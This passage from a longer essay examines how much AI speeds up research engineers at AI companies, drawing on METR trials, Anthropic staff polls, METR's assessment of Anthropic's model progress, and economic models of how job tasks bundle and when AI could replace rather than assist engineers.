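A few such tasks can distort the result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand, and AI cuts eight of them to 9 hours and the other two to 1 hour. Across all ten, AI saves 26% of the time. If the developer keeps those two out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

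METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to do tasks without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks on which they were not allowed to use AI. Developers who ran agents often did something else while they waited, so it was hard for them to say how long a single task had taken. METR concludes that the measured gain is probably a lower bound. It thinks the missing developers and tasks are a minority, which limits the error. But the missing developers include the heaviest users of AI, who presumably most resemble staff at an AI company.

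METR considered assigning each developer to use AI either always or never. Developers then couldn't hold back individual tasks, but even more people would probably refuse to join. Paying more for a short, intensive experiment or giving everyone the same fixed tasks might help.

Both trials measure something close to coding uplift. A developer did every task, with or without AI, so neither trial tested whether AI could have finished the work alone.

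### Estimating the hours from transcripts

Paying people to work without AI had become expensive, so Amy Deng of METR tried a cheaper method. She used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff produced in January 2026. A language model read a condensed version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same successful output without AI. Deng divided this estimate by the time the person had spent, counting every ten-minute window in which they typed at least one message. The resulting *time savings factor* ranged from about 1.5 for one colleague to about 13 for another.

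Deng calls these figures a soft upper bound on how much more productive her colleagues had become. The model that judged the transcripts usually gave longer times than people did. In a check against 34 human estimates, it was typically off by a factor of two or three. Its estimates also assumed a generic engineer, whereas people at METR mostly do work they specialise in and would have finished sooner.

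A bigger problem is that some of the tasks weren't worth the hours the model credited to them. For one staff member, Deng had human estimates for eight pull requests, and about three and a half of them were work the person would not have done without AI. That work made up 47% of the estimated hours. If it had been worth nothing, a time savings factor of 4 would fall to about 2.1. It was probably worth something, so the correction should be smaller.

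The factor also leaves out the parts of the day spent without AI. Deng's example is a researcher who spends four hours coding with Claude Code, at a factor of 4, and four hours in meetings. Without AI, the same work would have taken 20 hours, so the overall factor is 2.5. Amdahl's law gives the same result if the coding share is 80% (16 of the 20 hours), not the 50% of the actual day that coding took. But a researcher without AI might never have chosen to spend 80% of their time on code. In that case, the same work would still have taken 2.5 times as long without AI, but the researcher has become less than 2.5 times as useful.

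The person with the factor of 13 averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, while the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. METR's trials had developers do one task at a time, so they may have missed a gain from running several agents in parallel. Alternatively, the additional tasks may have been the less valuable ones, but it's impossible to tell from the transcripts.

These transcripts are even weaker evidence about whether AI can replace researchers than about how much it increases their output. In each one, a person decided what to ask for and when the result was good enough. People also bring AI the tasks they expect it to do well, so an agent could succeed at nearly everything in the transcripts and still fail at the rest of the job.

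In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value. Speed meant the raw difference in how long a task takes with and without AI, and value meant whatever respondents, their team or their leadership would find valuable. An engineer might use AI to build a set of charts in one hour instead of ten, and so report a speed uplift of 10, even though the charts make the week only slightly more valuable. Speed can also understate the benefit of AI when it lets someone take on a more important task.

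Value in this sense is close to researcher uplift, so the question about value is the better of the two for estimating a company's gain. METR also asked how much respondents spend on AI tools and what payment they would accept to give them up. This ties their opinions about usefulness to money, though the payment was hypothetical. But these are still people's own judgements, of the kind that the 16 developers got wrong in 2025. They also concern how much a tool is worth to its user, which is separate from whether an employer could do without that user.

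### What Anthropic's staff report

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees across its research teams about Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. The median respondent estimated that they produced around four times as much as they would have without any AI. Anthropic asked about the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some of the work that people do only because AI makes it easy. The company expects the true uplift was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and it cites METR's finding that developers overestimate their gains. It still considers the overall claim plausible.

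Reported productivity gains have risen quickly. In a November 2025 Anthropic poll, heavy users reported a median productivity multiple of 2 and a mean above 3. *wunan's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, quotes METR's Hjalmar Wijk, who suspected that even those figures were too high. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October 2026, employees with access to the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI. This was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

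The October figure comes from informal polls on the company's Slack. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave the polls very little weight because people answered with little effort and individual gains don't produce an equal gain for the company.

METR had criticised Anthropic's use of surveys before. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research in any field, partly on the basis of a survey of staff who used the model. The question in that survey did concern replacement. METR thought the answers provided little evidence because the sample was too small, the response options were too coarse, the framing was poor, and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other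 reasons, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. It also pointed out that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before fully automating it.

Greenblatt objects to the fourfold figure because Anthropic didn't seem to believe what it implied. If Mythos Preview were as useful as having all staff do everything four times as fast, then by his rule algorithmic research would be about 2.15 times as fast and overall AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. Anthropic's threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" is a doubling of the speed of overall progress. The company estimated that reaching it would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than the one it observed, or about 40-fold. By Greenblatt's rule, about 5.3-fold would be enough, and he thinks the AI Futures Project's forecasting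 model would require about 8-fold. Either Anthropic was using a very different model of how research works, or by "fourfold" it didn't mean a gain equivalent to all staff doing everything four times as fast.

Greenblatt suspected it didn't. He guessed 1.55 for Anthropic, and 1.75 for research engineering alone, and he thought well-informed employees would give a number closer to 1.5 than to 4. The table applies his rule to his guess and the other estimates.

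| Researcher uplift | Origin of the figure | Algorithmic research | Overall AI progress | Overall progress with labour exponents of 0.3 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | Greenblatt's guess | 1.27× | 1.18× | 1.09× to 1.24× |
| 2.83 | Kwa's inference from code output | 1.77× | 1.51× | 1.24× to 1.71× |
| 4 | Anthropic's March poll | 2.14× | 1.76× | 1.34× to 2.09× |
| 12 | Slack polls in October | 3.92× | 2.95× | 1.74× to 4.13× |

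A true fourfold gain would have made Greenblatt expect full automation years sooner, almost entirely because he would have learned that AI was already more capable than he had thought, and little because of the faster progress itself. This is the best argument for treating uplift as evidence about replacement, since an AI that makes people four times as fast at thinking and planning as well as at coding can presumably do a good part of the thinking and planning. The inference is loose, though, because a tool can greatly increase what a worker produces without replacing them, as a crane does for its operator.

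### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR instead measured how fast the models were improving. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic with access to internal test scores, data on computing power and headcount, and about 15 interviews with staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

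The main comparison uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or near 3.

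Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its model Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate was higher because the internal data let it include newer models that Anthropic had not released. Three of these had finished training between July and October.

The result also depends on how one analyses the scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across the alternatives that METR tried. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster than it is. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so models could be improving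 more slowly at work such as choosing a research direction.

Some of an acceleration of two may have nothing to do with AI, so it does not establish a research speedup of two. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it lasted. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

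If progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Applying Greenblatt's rule in reverse gives a researcher uplift of about 4.2. The uplift is 3.1 with a labour exponent of 0.7, and nearly 14 with an exponent of 0.3. So the October polls aren't impossible, but a twelvefold uplift would fit only if extra labour does very little for research without more chips. These conversions are rough because benchmark scores are only one way to measure progress, and because researchers already had some help from AI during the earlier period.

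The result was well above some informed forecasts. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private about how much AI speeds up its research. The public version of its August risk report put the gain at less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, thought this was more likely too high than too low, and considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed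 a low risk of catastrophe, but says they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. METR gave Anthropic a write-up of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The missing parts include estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying they were made because the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

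The redactions weaken the 80% estimate most. Readers can see how the benchmark result changes with the method, but they have to take the share due to AI largely on trust. METR's researchers did not fully agree, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

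METR's assessment, unlike the trials and the transcripts, includes some evidence on whether AI can do the work without a researcher. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. Bot Mutiny reports METR's view that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself. Some researchers described "signs of life", early results that suggested to them that such contributions could come soon.

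## How tasks within the job depend on one another

One likely reason AI still mostly assists research engineers is that their tasks are hard to separate. On the sparse-attention project, a mistake in the evaluation makes good code worthless. The engineer who wrote the code can usually debug it faster than someone else, and anyone who takes over halfway through has to find out what the engineer has already tried. Economists have modelled all of these effects, though for jobs in general rather than AI research.

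### One bad task can spoil the rest

The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it exploded because one of them, a seal called an O-ring, failed in the cold on launch day. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) argues that, similarly, in many kinds of production a mistake in any one of several tasks can destroy most of the product's value.

In his model a product needs $n$ tasks, and each worker has a quality $q$, the share of the product's full value that survives that worker's task on average. A quality of 0.95 can mean a 5% chance of ruining the product, or a certain loss of 5% of its value. The qualities multiply, so the share of the value that remains at the end is

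$$q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n$$

In the model, if ten tasks are each done at a quality of 0.95, the product keeps 60% of its value, and at 0.99 it keeps 90%. If nine tasks are done perfectly and the tenth fails completely, the product is worth nothing. Two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one, because extra work of the same standard doesn't make up for low quality.

Suppose the sparse-attention team writes its code and trains the model correctly, but passages from the reading test were in the training data. The model has already seen the answers, so its score is meaningless. Even if the team had written the code eight times as fast, it couldn't use the rest of the work until someone found the leak and repeated the test.

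Kremer also considers work done in stages, where a late mistake destroys everything put into the earlier stages. Firms then do best to put their most reliable workers at the end. For example, Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, then Rembrandt painted the face and hands. By this reasoning, an AI company would keep people longest on deciding whether to put a change into its main model, as long as they decide more reliably than AI does.

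Kremer's evidence is indirect. His model fits several known facts about wages, for example that secretaries at investment banks earn more than those at retail banks, but he accepts that each fact may have other causes. None of this measures how tasks combine at an AI company, but the leaked test shows why multiplying the qualities of the tasks is a reasonable description of research.

### How a worse machine can raise output

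Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, added automation to Kremer's model. Their worker has a fixed number of hours to divide among the tasks, and spending longer on a task improves its quality. The employer can rent a machine to do any task at a fixed quality, which leaves the worker more time for the others. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs*, sets the model out step by step. If the machine does $k$ of the $n$ tasks, output is

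$$Y = \theta^{k}\left(\frac{a\,h}{n-k}\right)^{n-k}$$

where $\theta$ is the machine's quality, $h$ is the worker's hours and $a$ is the quality the worker achieves per hour.

Suppose an engineer has eight hours a day for four tasks: writing code, running the experiment, interpreting the result and deciding what to do about it. The quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, so $a$ is 1. Without a machine, the engineer spends two hours on each task, so each has a quality of 2 and output is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16.

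Now a machine with a quality of 1.5 takes over the coding. It codes worse than the engineer did, but the engineer can spend 2 hours and 40 minutes on each of the other three tasks. Output rises to 1.5 × 2.67 × 2.67 × 2.67, or about 28. Gans and Goldfarb call this the *focus* mechanism. The table continues the example, ignoring what the machine costs.

| Tasks the machine does | Engineer's hours on each remaining task | Output if the machine's quality is 1.5 | Machine quality needed to take one more task without loss |
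|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 16 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 28.4 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 4 | 36 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 27 | 8 |
| 4 | – | 5.1 | – |

With this machine, the employer gets the most output by handing over two of the four tasks. If the machine has taken three, the engineer spends all eight hours on the last task and reaches a quality of 8. Handing that task over as well would cut output from 27 to about 5. To match the engineer on it, a machine would need a quality of 8, four times what the engineer reached when doing all four tasks. Comparing AI with the engineer's earlier performance would therefore set the standard much too low.

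In Gans and Goldfarb's model, automating one task changes the gain from automating the others, as the rising numbers in the last column illustrate, so an employer can't judge the tasks one at a time. Workers' pay can also rise in the model while automation is partial, because the tasks they still do affect the value of all the others. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the common indices of "exposure" to AI, which add up the risk task by task, will overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another in this way.

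The remaining result is that employers may have to automate several tasks at once or none. Suppose the machine's quality is 2 and renting it costs 23 units of output per task. Automating one task raises output to 37.9 but leaves only 14.9 after rent, less than the original 16. Automating two raises output to 64 and leaves 18 after rent. If the machine improved slowly and the rent stayed the same, an employer would not use it until its quality reached about 1.97, and would then automate two tasks at once.

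### Whether more hours improve the last task

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, remarked that if AI does 90% of a job, everyone does the other 10%. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans interprets the remark using the focus mechanism: the remaining tasks may be the ones that limit the overall quality of the work, and they become more valuable when people can give them a full day's attention. This holds only if the extra attention improves how well people do those tasks.

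How far the bar rises depends on how much quality improves when someone spends longer on a task. The four-task example assumes that quality rises in proportion to hours, without limit, in every task. An engineer who worked ten hours instead of eight would then produce 2.4 times as much, which is absurd, so the size of the gains in the table means little.

If quality stops improving after three hours, the engineer reaches a quality of only 3 on the last task despite having eight hours for it, so a machine needs a quality of 3 to match. If quality instead grows with the square root of the hours, spending four times as long doubles the quality, and the machine needs 4. If quality stops improving after two hours, the machine needs only 2. In that last case, the engineer gains nothing from focusing on fewer tasks, so giving the coding to the machine with a quality of 1.5 lowers output from 16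 to 12.

In Kremer's original model, the product can't keep a larger share of its value than its worst task preserves, because no task can preserve more than 100%. An engineer who does four tasks at 95% keeps 81% of the value. If a machine takes over one of those tasks and does it at 75%, the product keeps at most 75% of its value, even if the engineer does the other three perfectly. A machine that does a task worse than people do helps only when people currently do the remaining tasks well below their best.

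It isn't clear which of these cases describes a research engineer. More time for interpretation probably helps, since the engineer can check whether a surprising score comes from a bug. More time for choosing experiments may help less. The engineer could read more papers and run small pilots, but pilots need chips, and research taste may not improve much between the third hour of thinking and the eighth. If the engineer instead uses the free time to start a second project, the quality of each task stays the same, and Amdahl's law describes the gain better than the focus mechanism does.

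The most direct evidence for focus comes from a field experiment with supermarket cashiers. *Automation Enables Specialization* reports that the cashiers alternated between their normal job, scanning purchases and taking payment, and a job with scanning only. They were more than 10% more productive at scanning when they didn't also take payment, and neither practice nor a different mix of customers explained the gain. This is much smaller than the gain in the simple model, where dropping one of two tasks would double the quality of the other, although scanning speed is a poor guide to research judgement. Gans lists the data that researchers still need, including how workers spend their time before and after adopting AI and how good their work is on the tasks they keep.

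### Tasks that are costly to separate

In Gans and Goldfarb's model, a machine can take over any task without making the others harder. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model of a job with two tasks, AI can either help a person with one task or do that task alone while the person does the other. The outcome depends on the cost of separating the tasks, so two jobs with equally automatable tasks can fare quite differently. In a *weak bundle*, separating the tasks costs little, so AI takes over one and the job becomes narrower. In a *strong bundle*, separating them costs more than it saves, so AI improves the person's work but the person keeps the whole job.

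Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, explains in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* that a bundle of tasks can be strong because nobody can tell in advance which tasks a piece of work will need. For example, a customer may ring about a simple bug and turn out to have a much harder problem with their account. Yanhui Wu spent time at a Chinese customer service firm that had used its own specialised model for two years. One of its managers said that separating routine requests from delicate ones would mean constantly switching between AI and people, which would cost too much.

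When a new model scores a point lower on a reading test, the cause may be a typo in the code or a flaw in the research idea. A company could give AI the easy bugs and keep the hard ones for engineers if it knew which were which, but finding out is most of the work of debugging.

Doing one task can also make a person better at another. Garicano's example is a radiologist who reads a scan better after talking to the patient. Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) quotes an example closer to AI research from the economist Philip Trammell. In it, a programmer spends half the time coding and half debugging, and AI takes over the coding. If the programmer needs twice as long to debug code that someone else wrote, AI saves no time. Trammell adds that a study by Shen and Tamkin found basically this effect.

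In the invented 40-hour week, the engineer spends 16 hours coding and 10 debugging. If AI does the coding but debugging takes twice as long, the week's work takes 34 hours instead of the expected 24. The engineer may also choose to keep writing some of the code. Trammell's *Workflows and Automation* predicts that people will keep doing tasks a machine could do, because the practice makes them better at the tasks it can't do. Automating the first few tasks in a group linked in this way then adds little or nothing to output.

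Responsibility can also keep a job's tasks together. When AI drafts something and a person signs it, it's hard to tell whose part failed if the result goes wrong. Silicon Continent points out that banks, regulators and clients want someone to blame. Garicano adds that a firm can dismiss a manager who fails and a court can hold a person liable, while an AI agent has no money or reputation of its own to lose.

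This argument is stronger for accountants than for research engineers. A bank relies on an accountant's signature on an audit, but no client relies on a research engineer's signature, and if a model causes harm, the company is more likely to be sued than the engineer. The engineer's responsibility is within the company. Colleagues who must decide whether to spend a large amount of computing power on a change want to question someone who understands it and will still be there if it fails.

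Garicano's examples from other jobs suggest that bundles matter, but they don't test the theory. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne gave accountants and auditors a 94% chance of automation. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics now expects the number of accountants and auditors to grow 5% by 2034, and the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks, whose work is easier to split off, to fall 6%. Websites took over flight and hotel bookings from travel agents, whose number has fallen more than 60% from its peak, though those who remain sell more elaborate advice. Garicano chose these cases knowing how they turned out, and the accounting figures are partly a projection. *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk he gave in July, concedes that there is little good research on which bundles will survive.

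### Why AI may take a step it does badly

Tasks that are easy to separate may still be more efficient to keep together, because someone has to check the work and pass it on at each break. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) modeled this extra work in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. (Mert Demirer also co-wrote the GitHub study of code and releases.) They treat production as a fixed sequence of necessary steps. A person can do a step by hand or have AI attempt it, writing instructions and checking the output each time until an attempt succeeds. If AI does several steps in a row, which they call a *chain*, the person checks only the last output.

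Let $t$ be the time it takes to instruct AI and check its output once, and let $q_1, \dots, q_m$ be AI's chances of success at the steps in the chain. An attempt works only if every step does, so the expected human time is

$$\frac{t}{q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_m}$$

Their main example has three steps. The table uses their numbers, read as minutes, with research tasks invented to go with them.

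| Step | Time by hand | Time for one check | AI's success rate | Expected time with AI, step done separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the test data | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Adjusting a delicate setting | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Running the evaluation | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If the engineer considers each step separately, it makes sense to do the first two by hand and give AI the third. That takes 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three as a chain, an attempt succeeds about a quarter of the time, but each attempt takes only four minutes of the engineer's time, so the expected total is 15.6 minutes.

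AI therefore adjusts the setting, even though it fails at this 70% of the time and the engineer could do it in six minutes. If the engineer did it by hand, the chain would break there, and the engineer would also have to prepare the data or spend 25 minutes checking the data AI prepared. The worse machine is useful here because it removes a check, whereas in the O-ring example it is useful because it frees time for better work elsewhere.

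The saving assumes that checking the last output reveals a mistake made anywhere in the chain, which is often untrue in research. A badly chosen setting may produce a plausible score, like the programs in Owen's interviews that run but give wrong numbers. The engineer would then have to look back through the earlier steps. With the figures used here, the chain takes less time than the separate steps only if each check takes under about nine minutes.

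In the model, AI's attempts are also free. Demirer and colleagues correctly note that adding a cost per attempt would leave the same forces at work, but the size of that cost matters. Four attempts at a ten-minute test are cheap, but four attempts at a training run that occupies thousands of chips for a week are so expensive that a company would pay a person to check the settings first.

The order of the steps also matters. Demirer and colleagues consider four steps, two that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the good and bad steps alternate, people do all four by hand, which takes 28 minutes. If the two good steps are next to each other, AI does both with one check, and the total falls to about 24 minutes. The tasks are the same in both cases, so the percentage that can be automated would not reflect the difference. In AI research, coding, launching a run and watching it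 follow one another and could form a chain. If the engineer has to approve a design halfway through, the chain splits into two shorter ones.

### Why the gains can come in jumps

Chains also help explain why AI could improve for years with little effect on a job and then change it quickly. Demirer and colleagues describe a job with an easy step and a hard one, and measure AI quality by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. AI succeeds at the easy step with probability $\alpha$ and at the hard one with probability $\alpha^{11}$, so small imperfections matter much more in the hard step.

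When $\alpha$ is below 0.5, the person does both steps by hand, which takes 14 minutes. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, AI does the easy step and the person does the hard one, and the time falls slowly to 10.3 minutes. Above 0.92, it is faster to give AI both steps as a chain, and the time falls to 4 minutes as $\alpha$ approaches 1. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.92 to 1 therefore saves more than six minutes, while the much larger increase from 0.5 to 0.92 saves less than four. The switch itself saves no time, because the two arrangements take equally long at that point, but the person stops doing the hard step and each further improvement in AI saves more time than before.

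Demirer and colleagues looked for signs of chains in two datasets. One covers 872 American occupations from O*NET, which lists tasks but not their order, so they asked a language model, GPT-5-mini, to order them. The other covers 525 business processes, such as procurement, for which practitioners had recorded the order of tasks. To identify which tasks people use AI for, they used an index Anthropic published in 2025 that matches conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks.

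Tasks done with AI tended to come next to each other. Runs of consecutive AI tasks averaged 1.45 tasks in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes, longer than when the task order was shuffled at random. With differences between types of occupation or task accounted for, people were 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to use AI for a task if they also used it for the task just before or after. In the business processes, AI also did less of the work where the steps suited to it were scattered. The study could not detect this effect across occupations.

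These results fit the model but don't show that it's right. They are associations, and neighbouring tasks may resemble each other in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The data also don't show whether anyone checked the output between two neighbouring tasks, which separates a chain from two uses of AI in a row. An average run of 1.45 tasks suggests that long chains were rare when Anthropic collected the conversations, though they are probably more common now.

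### Passing unfinished work to someone else

Demirer and colleagues add another cost, for handovers between workers. Whoever takes over has to learn what the previous worker did and why, and the previous worker has to put the work into a form that someone else can use. How much work this takes depends on where the handover happens. A working evaluation script is easy to pass on, but a half-finished investigation into a low score isn't, because the next person needs to know which explanations the engineer has ruled out and how firmly.

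An everyday example is a professor who wipes the board during a lecture. Someone paid less could do it, but finding that person and explaining the job would take longer than wiping the board. Research engineers probably keep many small tasks for this reason. Changing one setting in the middle of an experiment may take a minute, while describing the experiment well enough for an AI agent to change the right setting may take five.

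In William Blair's *The Work AI Cannot Reach*, Garicano describes lost context as one drawback of separating a task from a job. Much of this context is not written down. An engineer may remember that a particular machine gives strange results when it is hot, or that a colleague tried the same idea in spring and dropped it for reasons unrelated to its merits. An AI system that doesn't know these things can waste a week even if it does every listed task competently.

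### What happens if AI keeps the context

People can write down what they know about their work and AI systems can store it, so each note an engineer writes for an agent makes the next task easier to hand over. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft and found that they increasingly record what they know as context and standards for AI to follow. About 12% described new kinds of work centred on building for AI agents and directing them. Demirer and colleagues also expect AI to make handovers easier by summarising what someone has done and drafting the documentation.

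Gans (2026) finds in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* that AI can change which tasks belong to which job by reducing the loss of context, without automating anything. If machines connect to the work through standard interfaces, the reorganisation happens abruptly, in discrete steps. Markus' Academy reports that Garicano, too, considers the separation of tasks the real threat to workers. If coordination becomes easy, AI takes over more of the tasks and leaves workers with little of their original jobs.

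Another objection to relying on strong bundles is that the theory explains only why it's inefficient to divide a job between a person and an AI. If one AI system can write the code, debug it, watch the run and interpret the result, the job doesn't need to be divided, and the AI keeps the shared context. Having written the code would then help the AI debug it, as it helps an engineer.

In the invented week, automating 16 hours of coding saved only six hours, because the engineer took twice as long to debug unfamiliar code. If AI then takes over the debugging, the week's work falls by another 20 hours, from 34 to 14, even though debugging was originally the smaller task. *Workflows and Automation* also concludes, more generally, that automating the later tasks in a group adds more to output than automating the first few. The gain is larger if machines learn by doing and one system can cover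 more tasks than any single person.

Employers have their own reasons to delay automation and then automate quickly. Imas imagines a task that costs $10 million to automate. If 19 other tasks still need a person, the employer spends the $10 million and keeps paying the salary, but if it's the last task that needs a person, the same investment also saves the salary. A reader of his essay concluded that such jobs might disappear overnight after a long period in which the people doing them became more and more valuable.

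This is compatible with the O-ring example, even though the last task there is the hardest to automate, because an employer can be most eager to automate the last task and still lack a machine that is good enough. Together, the two arguments imply that rising productivity is poor evidence about how long a job will last. The engineer in the four-task example looks most productive when AI has taken over part of the work, and the output figures would not show how close a machine had come to a quality of 8.

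The share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude leads rose steeply during 2026, which is at least consistent with a fast change. Longer chains would produce such a rise, but so would better models, even if providing context took as much effort as before. We can't tell from the share alone which explanation is right.

An AI system with a complete memory of the project could explain why it recommended a change, but the company would still need a person to approve the expense and take the blame if the change failed. That need protects the job of the person who approves the work, but not necessarily the job of every engineer on the project. If one senior researcher can understand and approve work that used to need five people, the need for approval preserves only one of those five jobs.

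## Why a replacement must beat the human and the tool together

Research engineers at an AI company already use its best AI, so a company that replaces an engineer with that AI loses what the two produce together. The AI could therefore write, debug and run experiments better than any engineer working without AI and still be a poor replacement.

If the employer can give the engineer the same AI that might replace them, and the engineer gets more done with it than the AI would alone, then replacing the engineer lowers output. To avoid that loss, the AI alone would have to match the engineer and the AI together. A better AI is usually also a better tool, so each improvement also raises the output a replacement must match. In the four-task example, that output rose because the engineer had more time for each remaining task.

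In a February 2026 passage quoted in *Don’t trust the robots, even if they won’t steal your job*, the writer David Oks argues that what matters is whether adding a person could improve the result in any way, not whether AI can do particular tasks. Even if AI were better at every task, it would still make sense to include people if the combination produced more. Oks thinks the combination is clearly better than AI alone in software engineering today, partly because someone has to tell a coding agent what they or their company want.

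*Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* largely accepts this as a description of current work, but objects that the number of jobs and their pay matter more than whether jobs exist. The objection is fair, since a company with 1,000 engineers might achieve very little if it lost all of them, but almost as much as before if it lost 300.

### The milestones on one scale

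Let $H$ be what a person produces without AI, $A$ what the AI produces without the person, and $T$ what the human-AI team produces. Researcher uplift is $T/H$, so the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March means $T = 4H$. This gain barely constrains $A$, which could be close to 0 or close to $4H$.

Suppose $A$ is 1.5, so the AI gets 50% more done than an engineer without AI. A company that replaced the team with the AI would still see its output fall from 4 units to 1.5, a loss of about 62%.

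Forecasters use several milestones for the automation of AI research, and some of them sound like replacement but come long before it. In the blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra defines three thresholds, *adequacy*, *parity* and *supremacy*. She had earlier defined "full automation of AI R&D" as the point when the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a milestone called the *Automated Coder*, which covers only software engineering.

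| Milestone | Definition | Condition | If $H$ = 1 and $T$ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | AI makes some progress without people | $A > 0$ | $A$ above 0 |
| Parity | Losing the AIs would slow progress more than losing the people | $A > H$ | $A$ above 1 |
| Automated Coder | The company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | $A > H$, for coding | $A$ above 1 |
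| Cotra's "full automation" | Without its technical staff, the company's progress would slow by less than 25% | $A > 0.75\,T$ | $A$ above 3 |
| Supremacy | Removing the people would raise output | $A > T$ | $A$ above 4 |

Parity amounts to $A > H$ because the company loses $T - H$ without the AIs and $T - A$ without the people. The first loss is larger whenever $A$ is larger than $H$.

The share of output lost without the tool and the share lost without the human don't have to add up to 100%. In Cotra's farming example, yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machinery, but they would fall by 100% without people, because no one would operate the tractors and harvesters.

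An AI can reach the Automated Coder milestone before it can replace the engineers. The milestone is defined by whether a company would rather lose its engineers or the AI, a choice companies don't normally face. With $A$ at 1.5, the company would rather lose the engineers, but it would much rather keep both. Laying off the engineers at that point would cut its coding output by 62%. The milestone could come slightly before $A$ passes $H$, since a company that lays off its engineers also saves their salaries.

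Cotra describes her 25% threshold as somewhat above parity, which is true only if AI raises the team's output by more than a third. If the uplift were just 1.2, an AI with an $A$ of 0.9 would meet the threshold while being worse than an unaided person. With a large uplift, the threshold is far above parity. If the twelvefold gain in Anthropic's October polls were real, parity would need an $A$ above 1 and Cotra's full automation an $A$ above 9.

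Her definition also refers to the pace of progress rather than the amount of work done. Under Greenblatt's rule, which uses a labour exponent of 0.55, losing about 41% of the labour slows algorithmic research by 25%. An AI that did 59% of the team's useful work would therefore be enough to meet her definition.

When Cotra wrote her post, she thought AI had probably not reached even adequacy in AI research. She expected that if agents had to take over all the work, they would get catastrophically stuck and progress would stop within weeks. She wasn't sure, because tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might still advance the field a little over several years. She also pointed out that nobody was likely to notice when AI first became adequate, because no company would hand its research to AIs that could barely do it.

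### What the extra output is worth

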